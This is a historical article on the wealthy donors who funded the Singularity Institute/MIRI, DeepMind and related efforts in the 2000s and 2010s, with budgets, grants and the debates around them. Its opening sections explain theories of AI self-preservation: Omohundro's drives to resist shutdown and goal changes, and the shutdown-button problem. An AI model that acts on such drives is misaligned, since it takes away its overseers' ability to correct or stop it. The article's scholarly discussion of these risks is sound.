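# The early donors to AI safety research and AGI companies, from the late 2000s through the 2010s

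## Who feared losing control of AI, and what they could fund

From about 2006, a small group of wealthy people, most of whom had made their money in technology, paid for research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. Several also invested in companies trying to build such AI. The group first funded the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By the end of 2021, they had also funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which became three of the leading AI companies.

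These donors thought mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Most worried chiefly about loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct such a system. Many considered this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. "AI safety" here means work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, especially through loss of control.

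### The argument

A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's 2023 history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the worry about control to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage.

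*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short statement of the Singularity Institute's case, described two opposing pressures on the speed of the explosion. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but the easy improvements run out first. The paper argued that the explosion would probably be fast, partly because there might be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies of the first capable program. Even sympathetic readers doubted this. The economist Robin Hanson had argued the point at length in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher who had co-founded the institute, and their exchange eventually filled a book.

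A 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, mocked people who jump from what an AI could do to what it will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would need a motive to do so. He thought people made the same mistake when they confidently predicted doom or cures for disease. The best-known example of a dangerous motive came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would harm people without any malice, because it would use the energy and matter they need to live to make paperclips.

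*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gave the standard answer to why people might not be able to just switch off an advanced AI. Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any advanced design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and gather resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. In a talk on the paper in March 2008, he used the example of a chess-playing robot, which can win no more games once someone switches it off. Suppose the robot can expect 1,000 more wins if it keeps running. Any action that cuts the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point is then worth ten wins to it, so it has a reason to take that action even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a robot that no longer cares about chess will win fewer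 games.

He allowed for exceptions, such as Carl Shulman's point that a system might gain by adding revenge to its goals, since a credible threat of retaliation deters attackers.

A system that protects whatever goal it starts with will also protect a good one. Yudkowsky said he would likewise refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. The first goal therefore matters a great deal, and someone has to work out how to specify it before the machine exists. Yudkowsky called this problem "Friendly AI", his name for a self-improving AI built to keep goals that are good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that relies on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, arguing that it would eventually fail.

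Most of the theory assumes that an advanced AI will behave like an ideal economic agent, choosing whatever action scores highest by its own consistent measure. Burden and colleagues object that people are intelligent without behaving this way. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself has good reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will keep paying to travel in a circle. The argument shows a pressure towards consistency, but not how consistent a real system would become. The shutdown problem doesn't require full consistency, since it can arise in any system that plans ahead and has something left to do.

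Fixing the problem also takes more than adding an off switch. In a later analysis described by Burden and colleagues, Nate Soares and others considered an AI that assigns a value to having its shutdown button pressed. The AI resists shutdown if that value is too low, and has reason to provoke people into pressing the button if it's too high. Setting the value so that the AI is indifferent to shutdown encourages it to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

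*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave two of these ideas their current names. The "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to many of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the whole argument to a general audience in 2014.

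People who accepted all this could still disagree about whether to pay for caution or for building AI, and both ideas had been in the literature from the beginning. Good opened his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 2003, Bostrom also thought the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. In a 2010 statement, the Singularity Institute doubted that governments could enforce a treaty restricting AI, and proposed developing friendly AI instead.

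### A marginal view and its two communities

In the 2000s few people took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Yudkowsky reported in his chapter that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He described the group of researchers, grantmakers and philanthropists concerned with existential risks of every kind as "presently tiny". The astronomer Martin Rees, though himself worried about human extinction, placed the writers who predicted runaway machine intelligence at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. He later co-founded a research centre on existential risk with Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors. In 2010 the Singularity Institute said it was too small to do the research it was calling for.

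The field grew slowly until Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Peter McCluskey (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, recalled Yudkowsky complaining around the middle of 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the problem. This was a slight exaggeration, since Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was also working on it. McCluskey gave the book much of the credit for the change that followed. Burden and colleagues, more cautiously, think its publicity may have helped bring in research and money. Neural networks were also improving quickly in those years, so it's hard to separate the book's effect from the technology's.

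The early audience for the argument was the rationalist community, people who wanted to reason more accurately and were especially interested in probability theory and research on cognitive bias. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place. Yudkowsky wrote about both reasoning and AI, so readers who came for his posts on reasoning usually came across the ones on AI too. The institute's annual conferences, the Singularity Summits, brought the same ideas to people in the technology business, so a donor could encounter the argument online or at a conference years before universities taught it.

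Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where giving does the most good, came to AI differently. Its early members focused largely on global poverty. They compared causes by asking how large a problem is, how much progress money can buy and how few people are already working on it. For those who accepted the argument about AI risk, the problem was large and neglected, but it was doubtful how much progress money could buy. Timelines dates the strengthening of ties between the two communities to 2013. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area. Much of the money came from people who belonged to neither community, and the donors did not all share one worldview.

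### What a donor could buy

Research was the simplest thing to fund. A donor made a gift or grant to a nonprofit or university, which spent it on salaries, conferences and papers. The donor received no ownership stake and could not get the money back if the work disappointed. Gifts to the Singularity Institute were tax-deductible in the United States. Donors could gain influence by earmarking money for a project or paying in instalments, and the prospect of the next instalment was often their strongest source of influence.

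Donors could also buy a stake in a company. An equity investment is money given in return for part ownership, usually in a funding round, when a young company sells new shares (seed, then Series A, B, C and so on). An investor who pays $1 million for new shares in a company worth $10 million after the investment owns 10 percent. If new shares sold in a later round make up a fifth of the company, that stake shrinks to 8 percent unless the investor buys more. The stake may make the investor rich. The company's managers can spend the $1 million on whatever they choose, which in an AI company generally means making AI more capable. An investor who cared about safety was therefore funding both safety and capabilities work, without control over how much went to each.

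Third, donors could get a say in an organisation's decisions. A director with a board seat votes on a company's or nonprofit's largest decisions, including who runs it. A board observer learns a lot by attending the meetings but has no vote and can only try to persuade the directors. One director among seven can be outvoted every time. Directors also owe their duty to the organisation, so a donor's representative can't simply carry out the donor's wishes. A donor can instead write a condition into the contract, such as requiring an ethics board to review certain uses of the technology. The condition's value depends on how precisely it is worded and whether anyone can enforce it after the donor has paid.

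A grantmaker might ask for a board seat when making a gift, and an investor might buy shares mainly to be included in the company's discussions.

### The main donors

The table lists the people whose money recurs most often in the cases that follow. Some of their giving continued well past the 2010s.

| Donor | Source of wealth | Years active in this field | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Internet business | From 2000 | Singularity Institute, which they co-founded |
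| Peter Thiel | PayPal; early stake in Facebook | About 2006 to 2015 | Singularity Institute; shares in DeepMind and Vicarious |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype and Kazaa | From about 2010 | MIRI and several research centres; shares in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX | Early to late 2010s | Future of Life Institute; OpenAI; shares in DeepMind and Vicarious |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook and Asana | From 2015 | Through Open Philanthropy: MIRI, OpenAI and university centres; Moskovitz also bought shares in Anthropic |
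| Reid Hoffman | LinkedIn | From 2015 | OpenAI; a fund for AI ethics and governance |
| Jed McCaleb | Cryptocurrency (Ripple and Stellar) | From about 2014 | MIRI |
| Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency (Ethereum) | From 2017 | MIRI; Future of Life Institute |

Most of them gave to MIRI, so its donor list offers a way to compare their contributions. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which runs past the 2010s and includes matching funds, lists Open Philanthropy at $15.9 million, Buterin at $5.4 million, Tallinn at $1.6 million and McCaleb at about $773,000. Tallinn's figure understates his part because the list has separate entries for the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($3.4 million) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ($1.1 million), which both distributed grants from his fortune.

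Hoffman fits the group least well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) lists two gifts from him: $10 million for the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and $2.45 million for a Toronto professorship on how AI will affect people's lives. Both funded work on AI's effects on society, a broader subject than loss of control.

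### How much money there was

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) gives the best yearly totals for the middle of the decade: $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all of the spending in 2014. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

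Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If an organisation also did other things, he estimated the share of its budget that went to this work. He tried to count money when people spent it, not when a donor announced it, so he assumed that researchers spent none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, he estimated how much time individual researchers gave to safety, partly by asking them, and counted about $300,000 per full-time researcher. He left out mainstream computer science on related problems such as software verification. He called his 2017 figure a very loose guess.

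The company estimates make growth look faster than it was. When a researcher left a low-paid nonprofit job for OpenAI, Farquhar's method could record roughly ten times the cost for the same person. Spending probably did double each year, but the amount of work done grew more slowly.

Estimates for the end of the decade are rougher. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Neither figure is directly comparable with Farquhar's, because the methods differ. A single large award can also distort a count based on grants. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.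 If the whole grant were counted in 2019, it would exceed either estimate on its own. Yearly spending appears to have risen from under $2 million in 2014 to tens of millions by 2020.

Even the higher figures were small beside the money going into AI generally. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, provisionally estimated equity deals in AI startups at about $5 billion in 2016, more than 700 times Farquhar's total for safety that year. Most of those startups had nothing to do with AGI, so the ratio exaggerates the gap between funding for safety and funding for the work that worried these donors. But philanthropists also gave mainly to other AI work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted $583.5 million in publicly announced gifts for AI from nine wealthy donors between 2015 and October 2018, most of it for new AI tools, research and teaching. Only one gift on its list,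 Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, went to an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

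## The Singularity Institute and its donors

The Singularity Institute began as an attempt to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), the couple who provided its first funds. Its name came from "the Singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the creation of smarter-than-human minds, after which nobody can predict what happens. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its main purpose in tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2001 to 2003 it worked on Flare, a programming language meant to help write that AI.

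Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute's public work began to reflect this concern in 2005, the year it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Its staff started giving talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky drafted his book chapter on the subject. In May 2007, the institute changed its mission to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI.

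The institute still wanted to build AI itself. In 2008 it helped start OpenCog, an AGI project directed by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. In 2011 its staff still hoped to recruit a team that would one day build a friendly AI. For some years the institute received donations both from people who wanted AGI soon and from people who dreaded it, since both could support it in good conscience.

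### Thiel's matching gift and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel's support began with an offer to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. A match gives small donors a reason to give at once, though it only adds to the total if the large donor would otherwise have kept some of the money. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. Jaan Tallinn and another entrepreneur, Edwin Evans, made a similar offer around New Year 2011, with a cap of $125,000.

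The first Singularity Summit was a one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Six more followed, one a year. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people came to the October 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Thiel.

The Summit attracted donors partly because of the people they could meet there. The 2007 Summit opened with a party for about 100 people at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse. Demis Hassabis used the 2010 Summit to reach Thiel and pitch him DeepMind. In a published exchange with the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky, Tallinn called the Summit valuable as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The institute sold the Summit in December 2012 to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education business, and concentrated on research.

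### The budget in early 2011

In February 2011, Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other members of the institute's staff. According to Karnofsky's notes, they roughly estimated that the institute spent $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, added by email that gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010.

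The staff gave enough detail to reconstruct most of the budget. The "everything else" line below is what remains after subtracting the costs they named.

| Item | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, researcher | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, researcher | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
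| Everything else | $94,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

A conference for hundreds of people could hardly be run on $94,000, so the total presumably leaves out the Summit, which the staff described as slightly profitable. Thiel supplied 36 to 50 percent of the institute's income. Without him, it would have taken in $250,000 to $450,000, which is less than it spent.

The institute was also fragile. In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, equal to nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. The institute later recovered some of the money through legal action. Willey was chief operating officer by April 2010.

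The money paid for several projects. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into two books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academic journals, and two other researchers were preparing work for an AGI conference at Google. The fellows programme gave visitors room and board for a few months at a time and paid some of them $1,500 a month. Murray said the programme had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost. Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would interpret the research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that the institute's circle was good at making sense of things.

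Only some of this was research on controlling AI. The central technical question was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using more money. They said that a project to build a friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year, but that they were still laying the groundwork.

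Karnofsky said that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest endorsers, and said Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas without finding one. Both men were donors, so their support showed that the institute could persuade rich and clever outsiders, but it was weaker evidence that specialists would agree. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel, but said that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind. He and Tallinn corresponded that May and June, after a phone call that also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

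### Karnofsky's objections and the institute's replies

On GiveWell's blog in 2010, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate.

In the 2011 interview, his main complaint was that he had no evidence that the institute's staff were unusually able. If they had rare insight, he argued, they should be able to use it to achieve something that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, well-regarded publications or commercial products. He saw little of this. The people best placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly ignored them, so the lack of a decisive rebuttal was little evidence that they were sound.

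The staff accepted part of Karnofsky's criticism. They were trying to publish more, and blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction, such as abandoning Flare. They disagreed with him about patents and products, because the institute wanted someone to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and releasing generally useful knowledge about AGI could work against that. Karnofsky suggested they prove themselves in "benign areas" such as speech recognition and translation. The institute's caution looks more reasonable now than it did then, because in 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models.

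Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that he should donate even if he was unconvinced, because even a minute chance of saving humanity would justify it. He called this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, multiplied by the harm, outweighs the loss of the wallet.

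If a donation has one chance in a trillion of preventing human extinction, it saves an average of 0.008 lives among the 8 billion people alive today. Including 10 million billion people who might live later raises the average to 10,000 lives. The donation then beats almost any other charity, even though the donor has no good evidence for the one-in-a-trillion figure. Karnofsky refused to reason this way, and the institute's staff said they didn't either, because they thought their chances were much better than tiny.

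In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky granted that reducing existential risk was a promising area for philanthropy, but argued that the institute's approach would probably make a catastrophe more likely. Even if the institute built an AGI with a friendly goal, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The proof might contain a mistake, the formal definition of "safe" might be wrong, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world that only showed up later. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that there would be no second try with an AGI.

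Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, calculates which route scores best and displays it, and the user can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. An "agent" makes the same calculation but carries out the best-scoring action itself. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that a tool-AGI would have no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. He thought people could also use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent.

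Tallinn had already asked Karnofsky whether it wouldn't be trivial to turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky answered in 2012 that anyone reckless enough to do this to gain power would also ignore a theory of friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them. His answer is an argument against the institute's research programme, but it doesn't show that tools are safe.

Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, replied by September. They argued that a user can see whether a route on a map is sensible, but a superintelligence's plan might have consequences that nobody could trace, and the program would have to decide which of them to mention. To rank plans well and report the consequences that matter, it would need a good model of what people care about, which was much of the original problem. They also argued that studying the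 tool approach was itself a job for AI safety specialists. The reply weakens the claim that a tool needs no theory of friendliness, but it doesn't resolve Karnofsky's doubt about relying on a proof that nobody can test.

Karnofsky also wrote that the institute had several features he associated with ineffective organisations, and that, given its finances at the time, withholding money probably served its mission better than donating. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded much of the criticism, agreeing that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong in ways the institute had not clearly explained. Karnofsky counted the admission in the institute's favour. The institute started a monthly newsletter in August, sold the Summit in December and took its new name, MIRI, in January 2013. Muehlhauser had begun reforming it before the critique appeared,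 so it is hard to say how much Karnofsky influenced these changes.

### What Thiel wanted

Thiel donated to worthwhile causes that markets would not pay for because the benefits were spread too widely or lay 20 to 40 years away. Universities and governments would avoid these causes too if they looked too unconventional. He explained this during the 2007 Summit, in an interview that the libertarian magazine Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a great example", and his reasons for supporting it had little to do with the questions Karnofsky was asking. Another example was research on ageing, for which he had pledged a matching grant of $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation in 2006, more than twice what he would ever give the institute.

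Thiel wanted the technology to turn out well, and he thought speed would help. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up research on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel answered that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, evil people would develop them, and that only a "totalitarian world-state" could enforce a ban everywhere. He thought it best "to just hit the accelerator really hard". He would not put a probability on the Singularity, but compared it to a communist revolution as seen from the early 20th century, which people would have been right to worry about even though they could not have calculated the odds.

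At the 2009 Summit, Thiel read out a list of possible disasters and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, covered the talk live and reported that about 10 percent raised their hands for robots killing people, the danger closest to the institute's own subject. About 30 percent raised their hands for the possibility that the Singularity would take too long to happen, amid laughter and applause.

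Thiel said that this last one was perhaps the most dangerous. He argued that American wages had stagnated since 1973 while borrowing kept growing. Loans are repaid from future income, so without economic growth, borrowers would owe more than they could repay. He blamed the recent financial crisis on technology's failure to produce the growth lenders had counted on, and said that global stability now depended on a "Good Singularity". The New Atlantis's reporter compared this to claiming a poker pot with a losing hand because one had already spent the winnings. The comparison is fair, because people's need for growth doesn't show that AI will arrive in time to supply it.

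So Thiel saw the institute as a way to reach a good future sooner. On a panel at the same Summit, he said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky, sitting beside him, also spoke of saving the world. Both could use the phrase because the institute still promised to build the AI as well as make it safe.

### How Thiel broke with the group

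Thiel and the institute parted gradually. In 2012 he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a personalised medicine company that Vassar left the institute to co-found, and in 2013 he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit. But he had stopped giving to MIRI by about the end of 2014. In November 2021 MIRI listed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, with a total of $1,627,000. Past contributors were donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. The foundation's total had not changed by April 2026.

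Thiel gave his own account at the Oxford Union in January 2023. *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), a blog post, includes a rough transcript. He said that the institute had been pushing to develop the technology faster, with a little care, when he got involved, but that by 2015 its people no longer seemed to be pushing. In his view, the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", after the arts festival in the Nevada desert. It had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, "to Luddite". He took as confirmation a post from April Fool's Day 2022, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of aligning AI and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Despite the date, Yudkowsky's pessimism was sincere.

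Thiel's account is only partly accurate. The institute was writing about the dangers of AI before his first gift, and in 2010 it doubted, as he did, that governments could enforce a treaty restricting AI. In 2015 MIRI was holding workshops on logic and decision theory, and Yudkowsky did not campaign prominently to halt advanced AI development until 2023. Thiel probably noticed a loss of enthusiasm for building AGI in 2015, and may have remembered it as the despair that came later.

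He also grew less sure about the technology. According to COSM, a technology conference, he said there in 2021 that whether super AI would ever arrive was "above my pay grade". On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he said that he disliked both effective altruists and luddites but thought that "this time around they are winning the arguments". In the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he also conceded that military competition with China made AI more dangerous, and said he would probably want to become a luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell ended with people going to the glue factory like old horses. He allowed that decades of technological stagnation might have kept the world from blowing itself up. But he thought global control over computing power sounded "even worse" than the dangers it was supposed to prevent.

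Thiel expressed this fear in religious terms in private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns. Thiel's version promises peace and safety but delivers a stagnant world state, according to *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He regards AI as the only promising way out of stagnation, so in his view people who want to stop it are helping to bring that state about. In the opening lecture, according to recordings reported by SpaceDaily, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave as examples "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

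Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and made the same case in an essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things. The essay presents people like Yudkowsky as well-meaning helpers who don't realise what they are building. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, pointed out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance software. Lichtenberg did not think this made the theology insincere, and the 2007 interview supports him, because Thiel already believed that stopping AI would take a totalitarian world state while he was helping to pay Yudkowsky's salary.

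In lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, Peter Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting public fear of AI to make themselves popular. Politico obtained the recordings. The dates come from The Insider's Russian-language report, *Техномиллиардер Питер Тиль прочитал новые лекции об Антихристе*.

### The donors who replaced him

MIRI soon made up for the loss of Thiel's donations. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky had by then changed his mind about funding this work, gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's contributor list puts Open Philanthropy's total at almost ten times Thiel's.

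The other large source of donations was cryptocurrency. Prices rose steeply in 2017, and some of the people who became rich had long followed Yudkowsky's circle or shared its interests. Jed McCaleb has given a little under half as much as Thiel. About four fifths of Vitalik Buterin's total came from a surprise gift in May 2021, when he gave 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $4,378,159.

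The contributor list names only people who want recognition, so it omits the largest donor, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced that this investor, who had already given $1.01 million in ether, had donated 3,001 voting tokens from MakerDAO, a project that runs a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Together the two gifts exceed everything Open Philanthropy has given MIRI.

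MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the new gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million or so became available in 2025. The yearly limit was five times the institute's total annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists two more anonymous Ethereum investors among the donors of at least $500,000, one who gave in 2017 and another in 2026. MIRI seems to rank these donors by size. If so, the 2026 investor gave between $1.6 million and $5.4 million, more than Thiel did.

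## The first investors in DeepMind and Vicarious

In 2010 Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid about $2 million for a large stake in DeepMind, a new London company whose founders wanted to build AGI. This was more than Thiel's foundation ever gave the Singularity Institute. The firm also backed Vicarious, a Californian company with a similar goal. Elon Musk, who feared AGI and said he wanted to keep watch on it, later invested in both companies.

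DeepMind's founders also had fears about AGI. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they made Google agree to a board that would oversee any AGI DeepMind built. They then tried for about seven years to get independent control of the technology, but failed.

### Legg, Yudkowsky and the 2010 Summit

DeepMind's link to Yudkowsky's circle was Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked around 2000 for Ben Goertzel, later the Singularity Institute's director of research. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won him a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian affiliate. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who was interviewing researchers about AI risk for LessWrong, asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of this happening within about a year of human-level AI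 at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Demis Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chief executive, came to AI through games. At about 13 he was the second-best chess player in the world for his age, and at about 16 he wrote software for the hit computer game Theme Park. He ran his own games studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience, and met Legg at University College London. Their co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had dropped out of Oxford and set up a helpline for young Muslims.

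The fullest account of DeepMind is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 other people. At the book's launch, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he described Hassabis's early attempts to raise money in London. In the late 1990s, one self-described venture capitalist bought Hassabis a lunch with far too much alcohol, then offered him a job as a currency trader.

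Hassabis looked for DeepMind investors in California. He and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, according to *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of modern AI by the journalist Cade Metz. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he began by talking about chess and didn't mention the company. He told Thiel that the whole game depends on the balance between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched DeepMind there.

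Metz puts the first round at about £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Mallaby said Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company, at a valuation of $4 million. The amounts roughly agree, since £1.4 million was then worth about $2.2 million.

The ownership shares are harder to reconcile. If £1.4 million bought half of DeepMind and the other investors paid the same price, outsiders would have owned about 71 percent of the company. Perhaps the whole round bought half, in which case Thiel's firm got about 35 percent. Either way, the price was very low, but Mallaby said Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than ten years away.

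### Nosek's enthusiasm and Thiel's withdrawal

Founders Fund invested largely because of one partner, Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Nosek had already persuaded the firm to invest heavily in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and by 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. He liked Hassabis immediately. Thiel was interested too, and told Mallaby that people like Hassabis have one company inside them, but he kept his distance. The partners also disliked Hassabis's refusal to leave London, so Nosek offered to fly there for the board meetings.

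Thiel's way of running the firm helped Nosek, because DeepMind would have struggled in a vote among the partners. Most venture firms hold such votes on investments. Thiel thought that voting would fill the fund with middling companies that nobody objected to, when nearly all the profits in venture capital come from a few improbable successes. He therefore let partners act on strong convictions.

The second and third rounds required larger investments, and the other partners began asking when there would be a product. Hassabis thought this missed the point, because AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete. By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more. According to Mallaby, Thiel had been comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, but now found it too expensive and too mainstream.

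A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history calls the second complaint bizarre. AGI was not a mainstream idea in 2012, but an investor looking for neglected ideas had reason to think that AI was becoming mainstream. That autumn a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In December Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind itself bid for a new company that consisted of the network's three creators and had no product. Google won with a bid of $44 million.

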